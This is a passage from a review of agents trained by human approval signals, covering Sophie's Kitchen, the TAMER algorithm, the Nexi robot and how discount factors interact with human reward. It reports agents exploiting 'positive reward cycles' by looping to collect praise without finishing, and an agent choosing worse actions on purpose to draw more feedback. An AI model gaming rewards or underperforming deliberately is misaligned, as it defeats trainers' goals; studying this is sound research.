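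The reason for this change was that praise and punishment carry different information. Praise means Sophie should do the same again in that situation. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent* that negative feedback is about both the past and the person's intentions for future action. If the player punishes Sophie for taking the eggs towards the oven, the player wants her to turn round now as well as avoid doing it next time.

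In an online experiment with 97 non-expert players, Thomaz compared Sophie with and without this undo response:

| Average per player | Without undo | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | 12% |

The first three reductions were statistically significant, but the drop in total actions was not (p = 0.095). Sophie also visited fewer different states, so she spent less time exploring parts of the kitchen that were no use for making the cake.

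The drop in failures is probably the most valuable of these results for a real robot, since an accident can break something. But these results measure how well Sophie learned, not whether people punish more when punishment has a visible effect. MacQuarrie does write that undo helped participants feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards, but testing the explanation for the bias would require comparing the share of negative rewards in the two groups.

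### Does feedback increase or fade?

Participants gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall, because it had with Cobot's users. Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action, and some were giving more.

The interviews suggest why. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie didn't react to it straight away. Many described her as a learner who improved in stages, which is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside. Sophie's behaviour seems fairly random during an attempt, and the benefit of earlier rewards appears only after she fails and starts again. People with no knowledge of the algorithm worked out from this roughly how their rewards affected her.

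At first, many people gave rewards for particular objects by clicking on them, but they later stopped. Several told the interviewer that these rewards "did not seem to be working", and they were right, because the algorithm treated an object-specific reward like any other.

The rising rate of feedback was not ideal for learning because, as Thomaz and colleagues point out, conventional reinforcement learning benefits more from rewards early in training than from later ones. People gave less feedback at first because they could not yet see that it mattered, and by the time they could, Sophie had already done much of her exploring without it. A learner that reacted visibly from the first reward might get more feedback when it is most useful, which is another reason to try something like undo.

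Cobot's users gave feedback at roughly a fifteenth of the rate in Sophie's Kitchen, but they trained it only when they felt like it. Sophie's trainers had a single session, a clear goal and a payment that depended on the result. These conditions likely made them more attentive, so their feedback rate is a poor guide to how often the owner of a household robot would give feedback after the first week.

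The two studies also cover different stages of training. The rise that Thomaz and colleagues report ends with the third quarter of the session. Participants could stop as soon as they thought Sophie was ready, so those who were satisfied could end the game instead of gradually rewarding her less. Cobot kept acting for months, so its users' feedback had time to decline. Feedback may well rise while people discover that it works and fall once the agent does what they want, especially if, as MacGlashan and colleagues propose, people praise improvement over the learner's current behaviour.

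In *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), a TAMER agent chose actions it considered worse when its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and trainers responded by giving more. This fits the idea that people give less feedback when they see nothing to correct. The technique would be awkward for a robot, though, because it would have to perform badly on purpose to keep its owner engaged.

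In a study with 51 participants, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested two displays for trainers. One showed how uncertain the agent was, and the other showed how well it was performing. Both led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display led to better agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on improving whatever measure they can see, so trainers who see the agent's uncertainty work on reducing it, which does not necessarily improve its play.

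This finding is also relevant to Sophie's gaze. Thomaz showed that players gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie was uncertain, and assumed that this was when she needed guidance. Li and colleagues' results suggest checking that assumption against the agent's final performance on the task, because a trainer can respond to every sign of uncertainty and still spend much of their effort on situations that hardly affect the result.

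## How does TAMER learn from a trainer's signals?

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) proposed that an agent should learn to predict its trainer's rewards. The agent estimates what reward the trainer would give for each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Cobot and Sophie instead treated a person's rewards as something to collect over time.

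The agent has no programmed reward function and must find the best policy it can from the trainer's signals alone. Knox and Stone left out the environmental reward so that only the trainer decides what counts as correct. They point out that some tasks are hard to capture in a single reward function because they involve several goals, such as driving fast, staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. In other tasks, the right behaviour depends on the preferences of the person the agent works for.

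### From a button press to an action

Let H(s,a) be the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s, and let Ĥ(s,a) be the agent's prediction of it. In Knox and Stone's basic algorithm, the agent repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step. The total is h.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with its prediction for the last action and corrects the prediction. If h is 0, it changes nothing.
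3. It observes the new state and predicts the human reward for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction and remembers it, so that the next signal can be matched to it.

If the agent kept a separate prediction for every state and action, the correction would be:

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α[h − Ĥ(s,a)]

This is the Q-learning formula with the trainer's signal as the reward and the discount factor set to 0, which removes the term for the next state. On a web page that accompanies their second paper, Knox and Stone (2009) explain how to convert an existing program into a TAMER agent. They start from Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next rather than the best one available. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the environmental reward with the trainer's signal, and skips the update when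 there is no signal. The programmer also removes random exploration and eligibility traces (fading records of recent actions that let one reward affect several of them). Knox and Stone also suggest lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or less.

A separate prediction for every state is no use in a game like Tetris, where differently shaped blocks fall onto a board and the player tries to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. A board of 10 by 20 squares has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, so a trainer would almost never see the same one twice. Knox and Stone's agent therefore describes each placement of a piece by a list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, that measure how it changes the board. The prediction is a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and a signal changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

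wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

Here the error is h minus the prediction. Suppose there are only two features, the number of holes a placement adds and the number of rows it adds to the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The trainer disapproves of one placement and later approves of another:

| Signal h | Holes added | Rows added | Prediction | Error | New weight for holes | New weight for rows |
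|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.01 |

After the first signal, the agent predicts disapproval for both holes and height, because the bad placement had both. After the second, it predicts disapproval only for holes. Two button presses have given the agent a preference it can apply to boards that neither it nor the trainer has seen.

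When no signal arrives, the agent skips the update, because silence is ambiguous. Knox and Stone note that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left because she is satisfied. If the agent counted silence as a reward of 0, its predictions would shrink towards 0 after she left. With α at 0.1, ten silent repetitions would reduce a prediction of 0.5 to about 0.17. Because it ignores silence, a trained agent can keep working alone. But some silences are deliberate. If a trainer raises her standards by withholding praise, as Skinner's dog trainer did, a TAMER agent learns nothing from this unless she also presses "bad".

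### Why treat the signal as a label?

TAMER relies on the trainer to judge actions by their long-term effects. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal on the right-hand hill, so it has to back up the left-hand hill first to gain momentum. The environmental reward is −1 per time step whatever the car does, so an agent that counts only the immediate environmental reward has no basis for preferring one action over another. A trainer who understands the problem can press "good" as the car backs away from the goal, and an agent that counts only her immediate reward can then learn to back up.

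This turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the answers attached. Each action the trainer judges is an example, and her signal is the answer. TAMER does not require a particular prediction method, so designers can choose from the many established ones for supervised learning. Knox and Stone used weighted sums and mentioned neural networks as an alternative.

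The predictions don't have to be accurate in size. With a low learning rate and a few minutes of training, they may never come close to the numbers the trainer actually sends. The agent will still choose the actions she prefers as long as it ranks them as she does:

Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) exactly when H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂)

The agent does have to connect the trainer's reward to actions, however. When Knox and colleagues had the agent predict human reward from the state alone, it learned nothing appreciable. They explain that the trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly through her rewards, which is very hard even in a small task. When the agent predicts reward for actions, the trainer only has to make the best action rank highest in each state.

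Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would also make a fixed label a problem. They therefore used learning methods that adjust after every signal and give recent signals more weight, so that the predictions can follow the trainer's changing standards. This helps only if the trainer keeps sending signals, and the agent still acts on the old standards for a while after they change.

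### How does the agent explore?

Knox and Stone found that an agent explored enough in their tasks by always taking the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the agent keeps repeating the first action that earned praise, the trainer can get it to switch by disapproving of that action.

The virtual dog's predictions all begin at 0, so its first choice at the start of the grid is random. If it steps right onto the green square and the trainer presses "bad", the prediction for right falls below 0, and next time the dog tries something else. Suppose it then steps left, which begins the longer route, and she presses "good". The dog will go left every time and never discover that going up is shorter unless she presses "bad". With α at 0.1, one "bad" cancels one "good" and makes the dog try up. If she has already praised the step left ten times, she needs to press "bad" five times.

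This kind of exploration depends on the trainer knowing that a better option exists. A trainer who has never noticed a shorter route, for example, will be satisfied when the agent learns the longer one. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer hasn't thought of or whose value she doesn't know.

In their instructions to the Tetris trainers, Knox and Stone suggested that if the agent wasn't doing what a trainer wanted, the trainer should disapprove more often and approve less often until the desired action appeared, then reward it heavily. Sophie's trainers, who weren't given this advice, did nearly the opposite, and about 70% of their rewards were positive. It is therefore unclear whether trainers would have gotten the agent to explore enough without the advice.

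### Which action was the signal for?

In Tetris, new pieces fall at intervals of a second or more, and the trainer judges each placement while the next piece is falling. Her signal clearly belongs to one action, but it arrives after the agent has decided where the next piece will go, so the agent can repeat a mistake once before it learns that the trainer disapproved.

In Mountain Car, the car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the car has moved on to other actions. Knox and Stone therefore divide each signal among several recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one.

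For this they need an assumption about how long trainers take to respond. In Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was never shorter than 0.2 seconds or longer than 0.6 seconds, and that every delay in between was equally likely. A step's credit is the share of that 0.4-second range that the step covers. If a signal arrives exactly at the end of a step, the credits are:

| Time step | When it happened | Part that falls within the range | Credit |
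|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s ago | None | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The latest step gets none, because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

The agent then multiplies each step's features by its credit and adds the results together. If **f**ₜ is the list of features for step t and cₜ is its credit, the combined list is **F** = Σ cₜ**f**ₜ, and the update for the list of weights **w** is:

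error = h − **w** · **F**

**w** ← **w** + α × error × **F**

Suppose the car accelerated left for two steps and then right for two steps, all in the same part of the valley. In a simplified model with one feature per action, left gets a combined value of 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, and right gets 0.25. If the weights start at 0 and α is 0.1, the trainer's "good" signal raises the weight for left to 0.075 and the weight for right to 0.025. The agent learns that the trainer probably liked left, whereas an agent that credited only its latest action would have learned that right was good.

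The delay rule still gives the action "right" some credit that may be misplaced. This error tends to even out over many signals, because an action that came next by chance will not come next every time. But if two actions always occur together in the same order, the delay rule alone cannot fully separate the credit for each.

Knox and Stone based the 0.2-second minimum on a psychologist's measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. Knox and colleagues had proposed a more realistic curve, with most responses close together and some much slower, and suggested adjusting it to each trainer's reaction times. The Mountain Car agent used the cruder flat range for everyone. The method also credits every signal to past behavior, even when the trainer means it for what the agent is about to do, as Sophie's trainers often tried to do.

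### What nine people taught a Tetris player

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. The trainers did not know which features the agent used or how it learned. They pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press a key several times for emphasis. Knox and Stone expected the recorded session of ten games to take about 15 minutes.

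By the third game, the agents cleared a mean of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Best mean score (lines per game) | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
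| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The cross-entropy method and the genetic algorithm are policy search methods that test many sets of weights over whole games and keep the ones that score well. They took thousands of games to reach their best scores, but those scores were thousands of times higher than TAMER's.

Some of the comparisons are less clear than the table suggests. Knox and Stone write in the text of their 2009 paper that policy iteration reached several thousand lines after about 50 games, not 1,500, and that it started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines. They also mention that an earlier version of the relational agent cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its developers rejected that version because it soon lost the skill. TAMER therefore does lead in the first few games, but by less than a comparison of 3 games with 120 implies.

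The agents learned quickly partly because of work done before the first recorded game. Their input was a set of features that other researchers had designed for Tetris, rather than a picture of the board. These features included the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes. A separate program listed the possible final positions for each piece, so the agents didn't have to learn how to steer pieces into place. The trainers practised for two runs, and only the third counted. The researchers also gave them advice on strategy and offered a prize to whoever trained the best player. Later versions such as Deep TAMER let a neural network find useful features in images.

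Performance levelled off after the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Total feedback rose until game three and then dropped sharply, although the games stayed about the same length. Feedback might fade because trainers are satisfied, a possibility raised in earlier studies, but some trainers here may have stopped because they had run out of ways to improve the agent. The data would look the same in either case.

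Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why TAMER's peak performance in Tetris was low. Small corrections with a constant learning rate have often worked badly in Tetris, whatever the source of the reward. The features may also be good enough to describe an excellent way of playing but not to predict a person's rewards. Policy search only has to find weights that lead to good moves, while TAMER has to find weights that fit the trainer's signals. A third possibility is that the trainers could not tell a good placement from an excellent one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody trained the same agent with signals from an expert program.

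Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by game five, so the later games mostly show fixed policies playing with different pieces. They provide little evidence on whether an agent would keep its skill if the feedback continued, which MacGlashan and colleagues later studied with COACH.

Extra practice in Tetris takes only computer time, so playing thousands of games is practical. Learning as fast as TAMER does, in three games, matters more for a machine that wears out or breaks things while it practises. The comparison supports using TAMER to make such a machine competent quickly, but not to make it excellent.

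### Mountain Car and two tuned opponents

In the second experiment, Knox and Stone had nineteen people train the car. Each person trained three agents for 20 trips to the goal, the first as practice. The researchers compared the other two with Sarsa agents that learned from the environmental reward and represented position and speed with the same overlapping regions.

Sarsa's performance depends on settings such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. The researchers tuned one version, Sarsa-3, to earn the most reward over its first three trips, and another, Sarsa-20, to earn the most over twenty. These two versions gave a stronger baseline for TAMER than a single version with default settings would have.

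On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than Sarsa-3 throughout. They also beat Sarsa-20 for the first five trips, after which Sarsa-20 did about as well. Over all twenty trips, the TAMER agents took less total time to reach the goal than either Sarsa-3 or Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the advantage was less dramatic than in Tetris.

The trainer made a large difference. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Some of this gap is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the groups by their results. Still, a designer who replaces a reward function with a person should expect the outcome to vary with the person. A technical background did not seem to matter. The four trainers without one did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, though four people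 are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The trainers were also well prepared. The written instructions, addressed to AI students and postdocs, asked them to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal. Knox and Stone worried that people would otherwise settle for an agent that was merely good enough. This was sensible for the experiment, but the results therefore can't show how well TAMER works for trainers who can judge a task without being able to do it. The ability to use such trainers is one of the main arguments for evaluative feedback. The count of twenty trips also leaves out the driving practice and the practice agent. TAMER reduced the number of attempts each new agent needed, but the total human effort was considerably larger than twenty trips.

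### Five behaviours for a robot

Both experiments took place in simulation, where the program always has access to its exact state and the trainer sees the same state on a screen. Neither condition is guaranteed with a physical robot. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a first test on Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot at MIT, which learned to face its trainer and to keep its distance along a straight line. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) then taught Nexi five more behaviours.

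Nexi could move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. Infrared cameras tracked the robot and an object that the trainer moved around the floor. The agent received only the distance and angle to that object. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for a reward of 1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth let the trainer stop the robot if it was about to hit something.

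The agent predicted the trainer's reward for an action by averaging the rewards from past times it had taken that action with the object in a similar position. It counted distant examples for less, which pulled the prediction towards 0. Without this adjustment, a few early punishments for turning left in one place could have stopped Nexi from turning left anywhere.

The same program learned all five behaviours. Only the trainer's rewards and the way he moved the object changed:

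| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Minutes with learning on | Whole session in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop close to it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
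| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The times cover only successful sessions, and Knox and colleagues don't report a success rate. The closest substitute is a web page, *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER*, which lists eight recorded sessions in chronological order. "Go to" succeeded, three attempts at magnetic control failed, and then the remaining four behaviours, including magnetic control, succeeded. Five out of eight isn't a reliable success rate because the researchers say the posted failures are only some of the unsuccessful sessions.

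Nearly all the failures occurred because the program's information about the scene didn't match what the trainer saw. Most often, the object had moved out of the cameras' range, and the program kept using its last known position while the trainer rewarded Nexi based on where the object really was. If the object had moved from Nexi's left to its right, he would approve of a turn to the right, and the program would learn to turn right when the object was on the left. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

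The other problem was that Nexi took a moment to change its movement after the program chose a new action, so a reward for the old movement could go to the new action. The credit rule allowed for the trainer's delay, which the researchers now put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but not for the robot's. They lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and all other actions to 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer had time to see each action and respond to it.

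The four behaviours taught after the alarm was introduced took much less time than "go to", but by then the trainer had also found a better teaching strategy and gained another half day of experience. The trainer was Knox himself, who knew exactly how the algorithm would use each press. The study shows that free-form approval and disapproval can teach one robot several simple behaviours, but it doesn't show whether the robot's owner could do the same.

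This kind of training takes close attention, even from an expert. Nexi's trainer had to make the right action score highest wherever the object might be, rather than just reward the agent for arriving at it, because the agent did not plan beyond its next action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013) that a TAMER trainer has to "micromanage" the agent. An agent that planned ahead might need only to be told when it had reached the goal, and Knox tested higher discount factors for this purpose in his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*.

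## Why do agents that plan ahead go wrong on human reward?

In Knox and Stone's first experiments with higher discount factors, agents mostly performed worse as the discount factor rose. Among agents with the same discount factor, those that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than those that did.

### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted trainers

One possible explanation is that trainers are short-sighted and reward whatever looks good at the moment. TAMER's discount factor of 0 rests on the opposite assumption, that trainers already consider an action's long-term effects, although the two claims are easy to confuse.

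In checkers, a short-sighted trainer approves of any move that captures a piece, even if that move later loses the game. Knox and colleagues describe a far-sighted trainer who may disapprove of a move that loses no pieces, because she knows it will end badly.

A discount factor of 0 suits only a trainer who judges each move by its long-term consequences. Her disapproval of a losing move already accounts for the loss, so an agent that added up her signals over the remaining moves would count the same future several times. If the trainer judged only immediate results, neither she nor an agent with a discount factor of 0 would take later consequences into account.

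A low discount factor can also help because the rewards people give often add up in ways they didn't intend.

### A loop that pays better than finishing

Suppose a virtual dog is one step from the door of a house. Going through the door earns +1 and ends the attempt. Stepping back earns −0.5, and stepping forward again earns +1. This is reasonable feedback from someone who wants the dog indoors. But one step back and one step forward earn 0.5 in total and leave the dog where it was, so it can repeat them indefinitely. A loop of behaviour whose human rewards add up to more than zero is a *positive reward cycle*, which Knox and Stone call a "positive circuit".

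At a discount factor of γ, looping forever is worth −0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … Each round takes two steps, so it counts γ² times as much as the round before, and the total is:

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing | What the dog does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Finishes |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | Finishes |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | Loops |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | Loops |
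| 1 | No upper limit | 1 | Loops |

Looping and finishing are worth the same when the discount factor γ is about 0.82, so the dog goes indoors only if γ is lower.

The trainer could raise the reward for reaching the door, but it would have to be about 25 with a discount factor of 0.99, and no reward would be large enough with a factor of 1. She could instead punish each step back as heavily as she praises each step forward, so that the loop earns nothing. This is easy with two squares, but in a larger task an agent can return to the same place by many routes, and the rewards along each one must add up to zero or less. Bonuses calculated from a potential function meet this condition automatically, but a person pressing buttons doesn't calculate rewards that way.

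The positive bias seen in Sophie's Kitchen makes loops that yield net positive reward likely. Knox and Stone looked for the same bias in 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

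### Discount factors in Mountain Car and a maze

The dog's task is *episodic*, which means it consists of separate attempts, and reward the agent earns in the next attempt doesn't count towards this one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested different discount factors in two episodic tasks.

The Mountain Car experiment reused data from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents to drive the car. Each person's signals were used to build a fixed model of that trainer's rewards, and new agents then learned from the model at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 trips, each ending after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal.

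At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car using up its 400 steps on every trip. At 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted reward per trip than the agent with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a discount factor of 1, and each drove repeatedly around the same circuit. These agents had often driven well at first and got worse with practice, as one would expect if they took a while to discover the loops.

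But the people whose feedback produced these models had all trained agents at a discount factor of 0. They never saw a car go round in circles, so they had no chance to stop it. In the second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

Trainers had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps of about 0.8 seconds each. The trainers first steered the frog to the water themselves three times and had a practice session. They then pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1, until the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

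The agent, which Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER, learned to predict its trainer's rewards as TAMER does. It also had a map showing where each action led. About 40 times per step, it went through all 30 squares and updated the value of each one:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted human reward for action a in square s, s′ is the square that the action leads to, and the maximum is over the four directions. The maze was small enough for this calculation to keep the agent's behaviour close to the best for the rewards it had learned. Any failure was therefore due to the agent's objective rather than to how well it maximised it.

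Knox and Stone published the success rates only as a chart, but the results of their significance tests match these counts:

| Discount factor | Trainers | Agents that reached the water all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | A rate between those for 0.9 and 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

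The agents with a discount factor of 0 also provide some evidence of the trainers' foresight. They followed a 19-step route while considering only the next step, so their knowledge of the route must have come from the trainers' signals. But these trainers had just been through the maze themselves, and people may look ahead less well in a task they know less about.

Two-thirds of the 42 trainers gave more positive than negative reward. All ten trainers in the group with a discount factor of 0 did so, but most of those in the 0.99 and 1 groups gave more negative reward. Some trainers had evidently noticed that praise wasn't working. One in the 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

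This adjustment was usually not enough. Knox and Stone found at least one positive reward cycle in 35 of the 42 learned reward models, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. The link between praise and failure supports the same explanation. One would expect people to criticise a failing agent more, so some other cause must have been strong enough to reverse the pattern.

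A designer could try to remove the cycles by making every reward negative, so that no loop would give a positive total reward. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is good. If the frog can also end an attempt by falling into a pit, negative reward on every step gives it a reason to head for the pit whenever the pit is closer than the water.

### Taking away the ending

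Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, changed what happened at the goal. When the frog reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and the agent treated this as one more step in the same task. A task with no ending is called *continuing*. (The 2013 paper also gives the share of trainers in the earlier maze experiment who created a positive cycle as 66.7%. The 2012 paper's 35 out of 42 is 83.3%, and 66.7% is its figure for trainers whose reward was mostly positive, so the later paper probably mixed up the two.)

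In the dog's case, suppose the door leads back to the start of the path and every step forward earns +1. A dog that keeps finishing now earns 1 per step, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, while looping in front of the door is still worth only 2.1. Finishing no longer ends the dog's praise, so the dog has no reason to avoid the door.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, because the agent collects the extra amount whatever it does. In an episodic task, a positive extra amount gives the agent a reason to put off finishing. A trainer's general tendency to be positive is therefore harmless in a continuing task if the agent can plan well. But the agent may still prefer a loop to the route to the goal if the trainer praises the loop more per step.

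Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. At a discount factor of 0.9, 14 of 20 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps. At 0.99, 19 of 23 did, the highest rate of any group. In the episodic maze, the rate at 0.99 had been at most half. Agents that received a larger share of positive reward no longer did worse, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below they did better.

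At a discount factor of 1, only 12 of 23 agents succeeded. This setting works poorly for a continuing task because any behaviour that earns positive reward on average has an infinite total, so the agent can't rank good behaviours by their total reward.

The episodic and continuing experiments took place at different times with different people, so differences between the trainers could explain some of the improvement. A further experiment largely rules this out by randomly assigning people to an episodic or a continuing version of the maze. Both versions had a pit closer to the start than the water, and the discount factor was 0.99. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that VI-TAMER agents were far more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version (p < 0.0001), with 15 trainers in one group and 16 in the other. This result also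 shows that the benefit is not limited to tasks where every ending is a success. The 2015 article contains material from the 2012 and 2013 papers, so the three publications do not independently confirm the finding.

### What a high discount factor gains

If the trainer gives +1 at the water and nothing elsewhere, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has enough information to find the shortest path, while an agent with a discount factor of 0 would learn only the last step. The agent that plans ahead could also find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind, or a new route if something blocked the old one.

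Trainers don't necessarily teach like this. Some trainers in the maze task said they rewarded the frog whenever it did what they would have done, which teaches the agent a route but not necessarily the goal. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful agents from the continuing maze had learned.

They first started each agent from ten squares off the shortest route, many of which it may never have visited in training. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the water from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Then the researchers blocked the usual route two squares before the water, leaving a way round:

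| Discount factor in training | Successful agents tested | Agents that found the way round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Not stated | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

So about half of the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 had learned enough about where the water was to reach it by another route. The comparison is imperfect because agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training. All of the agents also had a map. Without one, an agent would have to learn where its actions lead before it could plan a detour.

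### Agents that can only plan nearby

VI-TAMER kept the value of every square up to date, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. Most algorithms for large tasks, including Q-learning, mainly update states near those the agent has visited. Knox and Stone tested a version of their agent with this limitation. It considered sequences of up to 40 steps from the frog's current square and did not update distant squares.

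In the continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99, this agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The continuing version of the task was no longer clearly better than the episodic one.

Knox and Stone suspect that the positive bias is again responsible. Every square starts with a value of 0. As the trainer praises the frog, the values of nearby squares rise above 0, while squares it hasn't reached stay at 0. The unexplored part of the maze then looks worse to the frog than the part it knows, so the frog stays nearby, and the trainer never gets to reward it for approaching the water.

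Starting every prediction at a high value would encourage the agent to explore, but it would also lead it to try one action after another that its trainer had already discouraged. The trainer might well conclude that the agent was ignoring her feedback. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the trainer's average reward instead, but they did not test this.

Repeating that analysis on Mountain Car as a continuing task gave similar results. Agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.99 they took about 153 fewer steps per trip. But performance was best at 0.7 and especially poor above 0.9. At 0.7, agents took only 8.4 fewer steps per trip than at a discount factor of 0, a difference that could be due to chance.

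In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, the agent that planned only nearby reached the water ten times more often than the full planner (p = 0.04). It was probably worse at finding the loops, which can help when an agent is maximising the wrong thing.

Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors for practical applications and high ones for research in continuing tasks. They based this advice on experiments in one small maze and Mountain Car, and acknowledged that other instructions, interfaces or tasks might give different results.

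### Do people mean their rewards to add up?

Psychologists have asked whether people who reward a learner intend the learner to maximise those rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two ways to interpret parents giving a child sweets for using the toilet. The parents may intend the sweets as reinforcement and expect the child to think "this is a good way to get sweets", or they may intend them as communication and expect the child to think "this must be the right thing to do".

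Positive reward cycles help show whether a person expects the learner to maximise reward or is commenting on each action, because only someone who expects maximisation has a reason to avoid creating them.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The 24 steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up the reward a dog would earn on any route.

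One six-step loop goes up the path, cuts through the garden and returns to its starting point. It earned +1.20 on average, and its total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

A belief that dogs ignore the future doesn't seem to explain why people create such loops, since 92% of participants said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises rather than receive nothing. With the values the researchers assigned to scolding and praise, a dog would do so only if its discount factor were above about 0.79. Participants therefore expected dogs to have enough foresight to exploit the loop, yet still gave more reward than punishment for repeating it.

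Participants fell into two main groups of 17. One group praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. The other praised almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even steps away from the house. When asked about the task beforehand, most of the second group had mentioned getting the dog to the house, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

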